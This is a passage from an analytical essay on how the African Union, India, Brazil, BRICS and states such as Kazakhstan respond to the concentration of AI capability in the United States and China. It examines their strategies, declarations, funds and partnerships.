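Couldry and Mejias trace the idea through universities, the Global Voices project and even a scientist at Google DeepMind, Shakir Mohamed, who has used decolonial theory to argue for fairer AI. The vocabulary is used mostly by scholars and activists, and a government with a similar grievance may not have adopted it. For instance, the warning that countries may become "data mines" for someone else's AI strategy comes from Schneider, a consultant describing the problem facing Brazil, not from a Brazilian minister.

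Governments have often preferred to speak of sovereignty rather than colonialism. Slobodian recalls that Latin American states invoked national sovereignty in the 1970s and 1980s when they called for a New International Information Order to loosen the industrial countries' hold on cables, news services and broadcasting. Brazil now promotes domestic data centres in the name of "digital sovereignty". The language of sovereignty overlaps with that of colonialism but assigns blame differently. A government that demands sovereignty wants more control for itself, while Kinyua's complaint about the cake is partly about what such a government does with the control it already has.

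## The AI divide: the African Union's account

Governments that share some of these grievances tend to put them more mildly. The African Union (AU), for example, writes of an AI divide between countries that can build and use advanced AI and those that cannot. Its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which its Executive Council adopted in Accra that July, never uses the word "colonial", although the AU's 55 member states include most of the countries that writers on digital colonialism discuss.

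### What the strategy contains

The strategy's foreword sets out five focus areas: harnessing AI's benefits, building AI capabilities, minimising risks, stimulating investment and fostering cooperation. A later chapter adds governance as a sixth. The strategy then lists fifteen areas of action for 2025 to 2030, with farming, health and education as the leading sectors. It puts considerable emphasis on AI's opportunities, as Yilma and Wodajo observe of recent African AI policy in *Strategy as governance* (2026).

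Lost benefits are the complaint the AU develops most fully, but their size is uncertain. The AU quotes an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add up to $1.5 trillion to the African economy, "or 6% of the continent's GDP". But elsewhere in the strategy it puts that GDP at about $3.4 trillion, which would make $1.5 trillion 44% of it. Another estimate, of $110 billion to $220 billion a year, is based on the assumption that Africa gets 5% of what McKinsey expects generative AI to add to the world economy. The AU admits that evidence on AI's effects in Africa is lacking.

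Section 1.4.2 lists ten risks in four groups. The environmental risk covers energy, water and electronic waste. The two "system-level" risks are bias and loss of privacy. The four "structural" risks are gender inequality, lost jobs, the AI divide and threats to intellectual property. The three risks to African values are damage to social cohesion, to democracy and human rights, and to indigenous knowledge. The list omits concentration in a few countries or companies, which the UN's Advisory Body listed as a risk two months later.

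### Which divide

The AU uses the term "AI divide" for several gaps. In the executive summary, it writes of "an AI divide between and within countries and globally". In the introduction, it describes a divide between Africa and the rest of the world, which it attributes to a lack of large, high-quality datasets, powerful computers and skilled people. In the list of risks, the term mostly refers to a gap within African societies, between men and women or between people who are online and those who are not.

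These gaps need different remedies, and closing one could widen another. A large data centre in Nairobi would bring Kenya closer to Europe and leave Chad further behind Kenya. According to News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026), the AU's infrastructure commissioner, Lerato Mataboge, said that over 83% of funding for AI start-ups in early 2025 went to just Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt.

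The AU writes that AI systems can be biased because their data "are usually sourced from developed countries", which is a complaint about products that fit Africa badly. It comes closest to objecting to concentrated capability in a later chapter, where it writes that most data on Africans "is now available to a handful of companies", but it does not say what harm results. It then recommends protecting personal data and making more of the other data open, so that African developers can use it too.

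Most of the strategy's figures measure what Africa lacks. In 2023 the continent had about 97 of the world's 5,364 larger data centres (1.8%) and met roughly a tenth of its own demand for them. About 40% of Africans used the internet. Nearly all the strategy's remedies therefore involve providing more electricity, computers, training or money.

### Who dominates, and why it matters

The AU names the United States, China, the EU, the UK and India as the dominant powers in AI development, and never treats the United States and China as a pair. Its list draws on a 2021 European comparison that counted firms, research institutes and government bodies working on AI. Such a count makes India and the UK look much larger than a count of chips would. India is on the list even though it has its own complaints about concentration.

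The AU uses the word "domination" once, writing that generative models in English show "a kind of domination of advanced countries' worldviews" and threaten African languages and cultures. This isn't domination in Pettit's sense, since an American company could address much of this complaint by training excellent models in Hausa and Amharic and still have as much power over its users as before.

The word "dependence" never appears in the AU's document. "Sovereign" or "sovereignty" appears six times, mostly in passing, as when it mentions data rules that make foreign computers harder to use. Two uses matter more. The list of risks includes a warning that outside influence from AI developed elsewhere "may undermine national sovereignty", and in the chapter on investment, the AU wants African money to pay for most African AI "to ensure sovereign AI capabilities".

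These two passages are the best evidence that the AU sees concentration itself as harmful, because they are about who controls the technology, regardless of how well it works, but the evidence is thin. The warning about sovereignty appears alongside election manipulation and unlawful surveillance, so the AU may have had actual interference in mind. The warning would also apply equally if foreign AI came from twenty countries instead of two. Most of the AU's objections would disappear if a duopoly shared all of AI's benefits. The AU's vision for 2030 is to make Africa "a key player in the global AI landscape", which is compatible with there being only a few key players.

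The silence may be tactical. The strategy sets out what member states should do and also seeks foreign funding, so it was unlikely to include accusations. National governments have been less guarded. iAfrica, summarising reporting by the news site Rest of World, describes draft policies from Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya that identify dependence on American technology companies as a threat to security and sovereignty. South Africa's draft did too, but the government withdrew it in April 2026 because the AI tools used to help write it had invented citations.

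Some commentators see a bolder position in the AU's texts. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge concludes that AU documents consistently reject imported ethics and regulatory "mimicry", and connects their emphasis on youth with technological sovereignty. The strategy's first guiding principle, "Local First", supports part of this reading. But it also calls for African regulators to consider emerging best practice abroad, such as the EU's AI Act and measures in Canada and Britain. Pollicy (2025), a policy brief on African digital rules, finds that the EU remains the main outside influence on those rules, ahead of the United States and China.

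### A voice in the rules

The AU also objects to Africa's exclusion from decisions about AI. It says most discussions of AI take place in forums hosted by developed countries and that Africa has had little presence there, which fits the UN Advisory Body's count. It blames the cost of travel, poor information about events, a lack of technical expertise and a brain drain, with African experts who have moved abroad at the centre of these meetings.

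These are all things Africa is short of, rather than rules that keep Africans out. But the AU's list of forums includes the G7, and a larger travel budget would not make Nigeria a member. Most of the AU's recommendations address the shortages. They include training diplomats, agreeing common positions before big events, setting up an online portal about the events and bidding to host some of them. One recommendation goes further and calls for African countries to have a larger part in "decisions that might affect millions on the continent". That claim is close to the all-affected principle, and it would hold even if others made those decisions well.

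Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, sees the strategy as a way for African states to settle shared priorities before international negotiations reach their final stages. Spiniello adds that participation can be formally broad while control over infrastructure, agendas and concepts remains concentrated. A common African position helps African states influence the agenda, and possibly the concepts, but it won't change who controls the chips.

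The AU has since spoken more forcefully about its standing. In a *Keynote Statement* to ministers in Cape Town in September 2025, Haddadi, the AU Commission's deputy chairperson, said that the AU's place at the G20 table "is not courtesy" and that Africans no longer wanted merely to consume AI designed elsewhere. This complaint about unequal standing, which better products would not resolve, barely features in the strategy.

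In 2026, before the Geneva dialogue, the UN Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA) held a regional consultation, which an AU Commission director helped to close. UNECA's *Regional Dialogue on AI Governance in Africa* (2026) lists the consultation's aims, including digital sovereignty, closing capacity gaps and human rights. In May, the AU made Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, its champion for AI and digital health. Horn Review's *Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty and the African Union* questions whether the AU has institutions that could turn such leadership into enforceable policy. In November, AI governance was one of four subjects at the AU's annual security talks with the EU, according to allAfrica (2026).

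It is not clear that any of this has brought much influence. A report by the Lawyers Hub, a Nairobi policy organisation, found that Africa has become better able to regulate AI but has not gained a meaningful say over global rules (launch covered by iAfrica, 2026).

Organisations further from African governments are more open about who holds power over AI. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warns of entrenched "dependence on external AI solutions" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It objects to decisions by "a handful of large economies" but does not name them. CIPESA, a digital policy group working in eastern and southern Africa, published a statement from two civil-society coalitions (2026) that blames "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" and describes the result as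 neocolonial. This is the campaigners' position, not a common African one, and the AU has not adopted their wording.

### Kigali and the $60 billion

Sovereignty became much more prominent in April 2025, when ministers and officials met in Kigali. The guiding principles in the text they signed, reproduced in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begin with the word "sovereignty". The text promises "distributed sovereign compute infrastructure" across the continent and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI. The signatories were the AU and 52 states, every African member of the UN except Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

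The declaration also promises that a $60 billion Africa AI Fund "will be established" with public, private and philanthropic capital. No signatory pledged an amount, and the text sets no date. By January 2026 the fund was still mostly a plan, with no formula for contributions and no public timetable, according to News Ghana. African public debt averaged 66% of GDP in 2024, and more than twenty countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it, so governments seem unlikely to make large contributions. A Moroccan official was encouraged that the fund had at least been costed.

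The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme then announced that they want to raise up to $10 billion by 2035 (Developing Telecoms, *African AI initiative seeks to mobilise up to US$10 billion by 2035*, 2026). The East African Community has declared that its members will create their own regional fund (iAfrica). Some smaller contributions have already arrived. At a forum in Nairobi in February 2026, organisers handed out 1.5 million hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most used for AI, and cloud credits from Amazon and Microsoft (UNDP, *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact*, 2026). Google committed $2.1 million to help carry out Nigeria's AI strategy (Just Security, *Africa’s AI Strategies Cannot Say No*).

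| Money or computing | Amount | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund | $60 billion | Announced, no pledges in the text | AI Expo Africa |
| African Development Bank and UNDP initiative | Up to $10 billion by 2035 | Announced as a target | Developing Telecoms |
| Africa AI Governance Capacity Fund | $200 million | Recommended by the Lawyers Hub | iAfrica |
| Google's fund for Nigeria's strategy | $2.1 million | Committed | Just Security |
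| Computing time from the Nairobi forum | 1.5 million GPU hours | Handed out | UNDP |

The firmest items are the smallest, and foreign organisations are paying for much of them. The Nairobi computing time, 1.5 million GPU hours, equals about 171 GPUs running for a year. Meta deployed roughly 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024, according to the MIT Kuo Sharper Center, and a fleet of that size would provide the same number of GPU hours in a little over four hours. Even the full $60 billion would be less than the five big American companies were investing every five weeks in early 2026.

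The declaration also endorsed an Africa AI Council. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments with corporate and other partners, set up the council in November 2025 to make recommendations. allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025) names its 15 members, seven of whom are government ministers. The other eight include one person each from Google, Microsoft, the French telecoms group Orange and the Gates Foundation. These people know the industry and the continent well, but two of them would have a conflict of interest if the council advised on "Africa-first" procurement, because such a policy would mean governments buying less from their employers.

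### Partners the AU needs and fears

The AU's strategy calls for African governments and businesses to provide most of the investment in African AI, but it also plans to raise money and technical help from the rest of the world. The AU looks abroad because it considers private African finance for AI insignificant. It plans to approach companies that "often leverage data generated by African users", wording that suggests they owe something for the data.

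A country can use foreign help to become less reliant on foreigners, as many did when they built their first steelworks, but this is difficult when the partner supplies what the country wants to control. In February 2026 the AU Commission signed a memorandum with Google on AI and digital transformation. TechAfrica News' *African Union and Google Partner to Drive AI and Digital Transformation* (2026) quotes the agreement's aim of strengthening digital public infrastructure, and CIO Africa's *AUC Signs Partnership With Google To Advance Africa’s AI & Digital Capacity* (2026) reports that the partnership is based on the continental strategy. Google is presumably among the "handful of companies" that hold most data on Africans.

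The AU's leaders have also offered more of that data. In April 2025 the Commission's chairperson, Mahamoud Ali Youssouf, urged Africa to use its rich and diverse datasets to "power global AI models", according to Future Media News (2025). Sharing the data could reduce bias in the models and bring in revenue, but it could also make foreign models harder for African developers to compete with. The effect on Africa depends largely on the price and on who else gets the data.

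### "Cannot say no"

An April 2026 article in Just Security, an American law and policy forum, sharply criticized this approach. It argues that "development" is too vague to govern by, because nearly any arrangement can count as development. A data-labelling contract brings jobs and a foreign cloud brings services, so a government that judges both by their contribution to development has no ground for calling either one exploitative. The government then treats companies it should regulate as partners.

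Nigeria's AI strategy calls for locally developed AI in place of models imposed from outside, but it also says it is guided by a report from Google, which sells cloud services. The report recommends "100% adoption of cloud-first policies". Google, Meta and Microsoft also helped to run the workshop behind the strategy.

The case against the AU is weaker. Just Security says the AU's strategy ignores labour, but the strategy names protections for gig and platform workers among the possible gaps in the law. It does omit content moderators and data labellers, which is a bad omission given what was already known about their pay and conditions. Just Security also objects that the AU's category of "Development Partners" puts foreign technology companies on the same level as governments. In its call for action, however, the AU lists the private sector separately from development partners, though it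 asks both for help with data and computing.

The AU also proposed bodies that could, in principle, reject AI systems. A regional ethics board would review plans for large new systems that might significantly affect African societies, and independent national institutions would enforce standards and provide redress. But the strategy gives the board no power over AI labs in California, and member states don't have to create any of these bodies. The critics are right that the AU cannot say no to AI systems, but this is more because it lacks authority than because of the language it uses.

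One of Just Security's own examples supports this. South Africa wanted fair-use exceptions in its copyright law, partly so that blind people could get books in formats they can use. The US trade representative threatened to take away $2.38 billion in trade benefits. South Africa knew what it wanted, but it faced a stronger country that could punish it. A clearer statute would not have changed that, though Just Security blames the confusion on the word "development", which both sides could invoke.

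African governments sometimes refuse foreign deals. iAfrica reports that Ghana, Nigeria and Zambia rejected US-linked health agreements that would have moved citizens' data abroad. Kenya held back from the computing purchases that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 wanted. Their planned $1 billion data centre stalled, and Kenya may lose it as a result. Kenya's and Nigeria's strategies are among those Just Security criticises, but their language of development did not stop either government from refusing.

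Just Security would replace "development" with specific duties: pay parity for outsourced AI workers, rules on where African data must be stored, and mental health care and safety audits for moderators and labellers. These duties are good tests of whether a government intends to protect people. They would apply equally if the companies came from fifty countries, so they do not treat concentration as a harm in itself. The shortage that the AU describes would also make the storage rule hard to follow, because Africa meets only a tenth of its demand for data centres.

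### The answer from defenders of partnership

Defenders of partnership reply that nobody is self-sufficient in AI, so a government can only choose the terms of its dependence. Haddadi told the Cape Town meeting that sovereignty means "entering in partnerships from a position of strength", not isolation. Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance, whom the AU thanks in its strategy, told Rest of World that digital sovereignty cannot mean total independence from global supply chains. She would settle for control over sensitive data, better rules for public purchasing, local skills and clearer accountability for foreign providers.

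Zawya's *Why no African country will be self-sufficient in AI* turns this into questions a ministry could use: who selects the systems, who can inspect and modify them, and who can switch providers. A government with good answers would be much less exposed to a supplier's decisions, even without its own frontier model. A government can also own its data centres and still be exposed. Tay PeiChin of the Tony Blair Institute described North African countries that built data centres and then handed their management to an outside company, which left them at risk of being locked in.

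This is a good reply to anyone who wants full independence. It works less well against Just Security, which asks for enforceable rules and could accept most of Adams's list. African governments also mostly lack Haddadi's "position of strength". The AU itself says they have few data centres, little capital and a shortage of experts, which is why they want partners.

African governments could gain some of the strength they lack from rivalry among outsiders. *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (Okolo, 2026) describes China and the United States as competing for influence in African AI with different kinds of support. A government can use one offer to negotiate a better one from the other side. *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* (Musoni and Mabika) instead favors Africa joining forces with Europe. That would put a large market on Africa's side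 in arguments over safety and rights, although the EU already has more influence over African digital law than anyone else and might expect to keep it.

The other source of strength is collective buying. A single buyer for 52 countries could ask for inspection rights and local storage that no supplier would grant to Togo alone. Hilda Barasa of the Tony Blair Institute also favours a regional approach, arguing that no African country has enough work for large computing facilities of its own. But Barasa warns that coordination is expensive and that each government is tempted to make its own deal. Rwanda already has one with Anthropic, and African countries are competing to attract data centres.

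## Shared access and more than two centres: India, Brazil and BRICS

African governments that bargain for computing time want access to AI, which they could get without any change in who leads the field. India, Brazil and BRICS, a group of large developing economies that includes both countries and China, also ask for access, but their leaders often call in the same speech for a world with more centres of power. The United States and China could meet the first demand by giving every country cheap and reliable AI while still holding nearly all frontier capability, as in the generous duopoly. Meeting the second would mean making room for a third or fourth leader, which would end the duopoly.

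More centres would not guarantee access either. If India, France and Japan each trained a frontier model and sold it only to close allies, the world would have five centres of AI power, but a clinic in Laos might be no better off.

Official texts tend to promise that all countries will be able to develop AI as well as use it, but diplomats' use of "develop" blurs the difference between shared access and having more than two centres. A ministry can develop a speech model for its own languages on rented chips without making its country an AI centre, whereas there would be far more than two centres if many countries could develop AI at the frontier. A government that signs such a text can mean either, so what it builds and which groups it joins are often better evidence of its position.

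### The New Delhi declaration

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many observers hoped the summit would help middle powers shape AI and keep its benefits from going to a handful of American and Chinese companies. The declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has published with a list of endorsers, does not contain the words "concentration", "monopoly" or "dependence". The United States and China appear only in the list of endorsers.

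The participants recognised the importance of making AI resources more affordable, so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy AI" for their citizens. Only the passage on science might go beyond access. There, they favoured removing "structural barriers" to research infrastructure, but did not explain what the barriers are or who created them.

The declaration does not require its endorsers to do anything, and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times in about two pages. The main initiative on access is a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which participants only "take note of", a weaker phrase in diplomatic usage than "welcome". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) also found no concrete commitments.

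Press reports differ on how many countries endorsed the text. The first figure, 88, covered 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91, and Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted the two organisations as nations. The ministry's list now has 92 names: 90 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

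The 90 states can be sorted by UN regional group and compared with the seven earlier initiatives from which the UN's Advisory Body found 118 countries missing.

| UN regional group | Members | In at least one of the seven | Endorsed in New Delhi | Share endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 6 | 12 | 22% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 10 | 24 | 44% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 8 | 13 | 39% |
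| Eastern Europe | 23 | 22 | 16 | 70% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 29 | 25 | 86% |

This declaration has twice as many African endorsers as all seven earlier initiatives combined, so India did broaden African participation. But more than three quarters of African states have not endorsed it, including Nigeria and South Africa, the latter being the only BRICS member missing from the list. The ministry gives no reasons, and some of these governments may not have sent anyone with authority to sign. Europe is still much better represented than Africa, even at a summit that India presented as a matter of pride for the Global South.

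The declaration's omission of concentration is weak evidence of India's views, because the United States and China both endorsed the text and were unlikely to endorse criticism of themselves. The speeches of the host, Prime Minister Narendra Modi, are a better guide.

### What Modi said and what India has done

Modi was more pointed than the declaration. According to the summary of his opening speech in PMINDIA's *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), on the prime minister's official website, he said that AI "must not be a monopoly, but a multiplier". The line comes under "Accessible and Inclusive" in a five-point programme, so it is a demand for access, and read literally it does not rule out a duopoly.

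Modi also said that some countries and companies treat AI as a strategic asset and develop it in secret, whereas India believes AI will benefit the world only when it is shared. He called for open code and shared development. This criticises how the leading countries and companies use their capability, and they could respond by publishing their models. Chinese companies that release open-weight models have already partly done this, so the criticism fits the United States better than China.

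Later that day, Modi told other leaders that the aspirations of the Global South should be at the centre of AI governance. According to PMINDIA's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he added that for India, technology is a means of service, "not to dominate but to empower". He was describing India's stated approach to others and did not accuse anyone else of domination.

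India's public computing programme is large for a developing country but small compared with those of the leaders. Modi said it had 38,000 GPUs and would add 24,000 within six months. Even if all 62,000 were as powerful as H100 chips, they would provide less than a fifth of the H100 capacity that Meta deployed in 2024. The total excludes private projects such as Reliance's planned centre in Gujarat. The government offers computing power to start-ups at low rates and has put more than 7,500 datasets and 270 AI models on a national platform called AIKosh. Three Indian companies launched their own models and apps during the summit.

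These measures give Indian companies access to AI, and they are also the early steps a country would take if it meant to become a centre. India's technology exports likewise give other countries access while strengthening India's own position. Modi said that India is sharing its digital public infrastructure with the world, meaning systems like UPI, its instant payment network. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) groups India with China and the Gulf states as suppliers whose expanding technology offerings give Global South countries new choices. A country that adopts Indian software gains another supplier but may also come to depend on India.

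India also sided with the United States, at least on hardware. By the end of February 2026 it had signed Pax Silica, an American-led pact to secure the AI supply chain. Dias (2026) writes in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* that the pact then had only 12 signatories, chosen because they supply strategic inputs, and that Brazil was not included. Rafael Zanatta, who directs the civil society group Data Privacy Brasil, told Dias that Modi had spent a year accelerating an industrial policy for minerals, chips, data centres and workforce training that was "very much aligned with what the US wants".

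Joining made sense for a country that needs chips. But joining is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is a shared resource for humanity, since the pact is valuable to its members partly because others are outside it.

### Concentration or rank

If India became a third AI leader, it might or might not keep objecting to concentration on behalf of the countries still outside the leading group. It is nowhere near that position, so for now the only evidence is how it argues and behaves.

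The best evidence that India objects to concentration is its handling of its payment technology, which other countries want. India could have kept the technology to itself or charged a high price for it, but by Modi's account it shares it. No other evidence at present shows as clearly how India treats other countries from a position of strength. The call for open code also suggests that India objects to concentration, since a third leader that published its models would have less control over everyone who used them. The BRICS science academies have described the problem more plainly than Modi's ministers. In the *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026), published by India's national science academy (INSA), they wrote that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms", though even they turned immediately to a consequence, the deepening of the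 digital divide.

The weakness of this case is that a government gives up little by sharing payment software. A frontier model could have military value, so a government that shares its payment software may well not share its model.

Modi's arguments suggest that India seeks a high rank in AI. He cites its one-sixth share of humanity, its young population, the world's largest, and its pool of technical talent, the world's biggest. These reasons support a place near the top for India, but not for a small country such as Bhutan. The background note to his opening speech states that the summit's theme aims to "position India as a leader in the field of AI", and Modi posted that India is already "leading and shaping" the AI revolution. He ended the speech by inviting the world's companies to design and develop in India and "Deliver to the World", a slogan in which the rest of the world is a market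 or, at best, a beneficiary.

At the BRICS summit that India hosted in September 2026, Modi compared the global system to a pyramid of power and decision-making, according to *'Gerir um mundo em transformação com instituições antigas é impossível', diz Modi* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil. He was speaking about international institutions in general, but the comparison also suits AI. His complaint could be about the hierarchy itself or about India's place in it.

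On balance, the rank reading fits India's conduct better. India has joined a selective American club, is building national champions, and has not asked for any rule that would bind a third leader as well as the present two. The last point is weaker evidence, because the United States was unlikely to endorse a binding text in New Delhi. There is nothing wrong with wanting rank, since a third leader that shared its software would do more for Nepal than one that did not, whatever its motives.

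A limit on frontier development would be a harder test of India's motives. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, MK (2026) urges India to seek a temporary and verifiable slowdown, with independent evaluators inside the frontier companies. MK says a pause must not become a way for American and Chinese companies to keep their lead, and would pair it with wider access, public computing and systems in local languages. MK also criticises the Modi government for never publicly arguing that some technical progress may need to slow. India might accept a pause that kept it out of the frontier for some years in return for a share in the oversight if it objects mainly to two countries making all the decisions, but those terms would be much harder to accept if it wants to be a frontier power.

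### Brazil's word for it

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil has gone further than Modi, in stages. At the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, he warned against letting AI development become "a privilege for a handful of countries" or a means for millionaires to manipulate people, D'Auria reported for the Brazilian chairmanship in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. Lula may have been demanding only access for everyone, which would end the privilege. But he was speaking of developing AI, and if he meant frontier AI, the remedy would be to have more than two centres.

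In New Delhi the following February, Lula used a much stronger word, "domination". The Brazilian presidency chose it for a headline, which Planalto's *Mission to India* (2026) gives as "When few control the algorithms, it is not innovation, but domination". He treated control by a few as domination already, without naming any bad result that must follow, which is close to what Pettit means by the term. No other head of government in New Delhi is on record as coming closer to calling concentration a harm in itself.

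Two things qualify this. First, just before that line, Lula complained that a handful of conglomerates take the data of citizens, companies and public bodies without giving equivalent value in return. Better payment would resolve that complaint, since it is about an unfair price. Second, the few are companies. Lula would presumably object just as much to five Brazilian conglomerates, or at least say that he did, and LatestLY's *President Lula Highlights Need for Balanced AI Governance at India Summit* describes the remedy as regulating large technology firms.

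After signing agreements with India during the same visit, Lula said the two countries would make the Global South stronger, so that the world would "never again enter a cold war between two powers". Dias identifies the powers as the United States and China. Lula surely had their rivalry in mind, though "never again" also recalls the Soviet Union. This is the clearest Brazilian statement in favour of more than two centres, but it is about world order and does not imply that Brazil wants to train a frontier model.

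Brazil instead wants the United Nations to lead AI governance. Lula told the New Delhi summit that no other forum can replace the universality of the UN, according to ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance*. UN-led governance would give more countries a say in decisions without spreading capability, and it would bind Brazil along with everyone else. The New Delhi declaration does not mention the UN or multilateralism, and calls for "multistakeholder engagement", in which companies take part alongside states. Dias cites a report that Lula was reluctant to endorse the declaration, but Brazil eventually did.

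Brazil also works with American technology companies more readily than its rhetoric suggests. After the speech on domination, Lula met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to talk about attracting data centres to Brazil, and the two promised to deepen their partnership. Dias reports that Brazilian public bodies spent more than $200 million on Google products in three and a half years. Brazil is therefore adding to the dependence that Lula condemns, though this doesn't make him insincere, since a country can object to relying on a supplier and still need it.

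Brazil's agreements with India would reduce some of this dependence. They include a digital partnership that covers large language models, and cooperation on critical minerals, of which Brazil has the world's second-largest reserves. India wants those minerals in order to rely less on China, although both countries belong to BRICS and seldom criticise China's position in AI.

### China's signature

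The main BRICS text on AI is the leaders' statement adopted in Rio in July 2025, which China signed. Most of it concerns access: all countries have the right "to benefit from, develop, and use AI", rich and poor countries should cooperate on critical components and finance, and technical standards must not become barriers to small companies and developing economies. The leaders also supported every country's right to foster its own "technological autonomy". This goes beyond access, because a country with real autonomy in AI would be a centre, if perhaps a minor one.

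The leaders mentioned concentration in one sentence near the end, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work. They wrote that AGI could worsen inequality, create new forms of technological dependence and pose serious challenges for sustainable development if it were "concentrated in the hands of a few actors".

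China could sign that sentence without embarrassment because it begins with "if", concerns a future technology, and refers to an "actor", which could be a company in California. The harm it describes lies in the consequences, although "technological dependence" comes close to naming the relation itself. Elsewhere the leaders wrote of gaps between developed and developing countries, and China counts itself among the developing countries, which puts it on the side of those complaining. To apply to China, the sentence would have to say that no country, including any member of BRICS, should hold so large a share.

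Some of the wording suits Beijing. The leaders wanted to avoid barriers to AI development and supply chains, and the most prominent such barriers are American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. But the same principle, applied consistently, would also forbid China to exploit its dominance in rare earths, and India would welcome that.

China can, in one sense, sincerely oppose concentration in AI compute. On the latest figures, the United States has 72% of AI compute and China has 10%, so the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the standard measure of concentration, is at least 0.528. If the two countries split the same 82% evenly, the index would be at least 0.336, more than a third lower. China would see this as a great improvement on American dominance, but Brazil and India would have no reason to, because every other country would have exactly as much compute as before.

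BRICS members have mostly avoided raising this difficulty. The group works by consensus and has struggled to agree about the Iran war, so it has little appetite for a quarrel with its largest member about chips. Al Jazeera, quoted in *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026), reports that the war prevented foreign ministers from agreeing on a joint statement in May. Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026) reports that even the September 2026 declaration required negotiations over a dispute between Iran and the United Arab Emirates.

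Some of the BRICS language on AI is diplomatic courtesy. The document from the May meeting congratulates India on its AI summit and acknowledges China's AI conference in Shanghai, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. In September the leaders committed to "multipolarity", meaning a world with several centres of power. But according to People's Daily's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026), an account from Chinese state media, that commitment concerns the international system as a whole, and the passage on AI is about its "immense opportunities" for growth. Access to AI is the one demand that all members can make, and members of the BRICS parliaments repeated it in October (IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026)).

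At the September summit, Xi Jinping proposed that BRICS countries cooperate on open-source AI and large language models, MK reports. A China–BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center already existed by May 2025. *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance* (Sun, 2025), published by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, includes a photograph of the center's logo taken in Shanghai that month. Xi's proposal is a decent offer for a member with no models of its own, but it would also make Chinese technology the group's common base, so BRICS would add members to one of the two existing centres instead of forming a third.

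At the same summit, South African President Cyril Ramaphosa asked for something different without accusing anyone. He proposed an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI, with mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and investment in "sovereign AI capacity" for developing economies (Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026)). If BRICS set up such a mechanism, it would have to evaluate Chinese models as well as American ones. If someone funded the investment, more countries would be able to build AI. Lula might have supported both proposals, but he was the only leader of the four founding countries who did not attend, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Cúpula do Brics reafirma falta de coesão do bloco* (2026).

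### States that gain from the rivalry

The United States and China are both courting some governments, which gives those governments a good reason not to complain about the duopoly. Kazakhstan is the clearest case. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. In June its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington to join Pax Silica. Three weeks later he travelled to Shanghai, where Kazakhstan and 28 other countries became founding members of China's rival body, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

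Fortune's *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a deal involving Nvidia to invest up to $10 billion in a "data center valley" in Kazakhstan. It also describes Chinese direct investment in the country, which local officials put at a record $2.8 billion in 2025. The two sums are not comparable, because the first is the maximum for a single AI project and the second covers a year of investment across all sectors. But they show why a country of 21 million people would rather keep working with both powers. "We don't want this binary choice," said Dana Masalimova, a Kazakh scholar and former diplomat.

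Kazakhstan's interest differs from what India and Brazil demand. It already has some access. A world with eight centres of AI power would give it more sellers to choose from, but no seller would offer it more to keep it away from a particular rival. It does best with two powers that compete hard and let others deal with both. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls such places "swing countries" and thinks the competition gives them power.

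Few states can copy this, because a country with neither minerals nor money has nothing for the two powers to compete for. Kazakhstan has minerals that AI hardware needs and cheap electricity for data centres, which have become a political problem in the United States. The United Arab Emirates has money and energy. It belongs to BRICS, and American companies will help run an enormous campus planned for Abu Dhabi. It is also one of the Gulf states that now offer technology to poorer countries. This shift from customer to supplier puts it closer to India's position than to Kazakhstan's.

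Even Kazakhstan may not be able to keep working with both sides. China's embassy in Washington described China as a major country but told the Associated Press that "AI should not be owned by major countries". Beijing presents its organisation as open to all because it needs members. The US State Department has warned that it will not regard a country as a trusted member of Pax Silica if that country is "substantively engaging" in projects with a rival vision of AI, but it has not defined what counts as substantive. Kazakhstan's membership of the Chinese body very probably does, and India, which belongs to Pax Silica, will have to consider whether working with Xi on open-source models would too.

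## Dependence on a supplier that can cut off access

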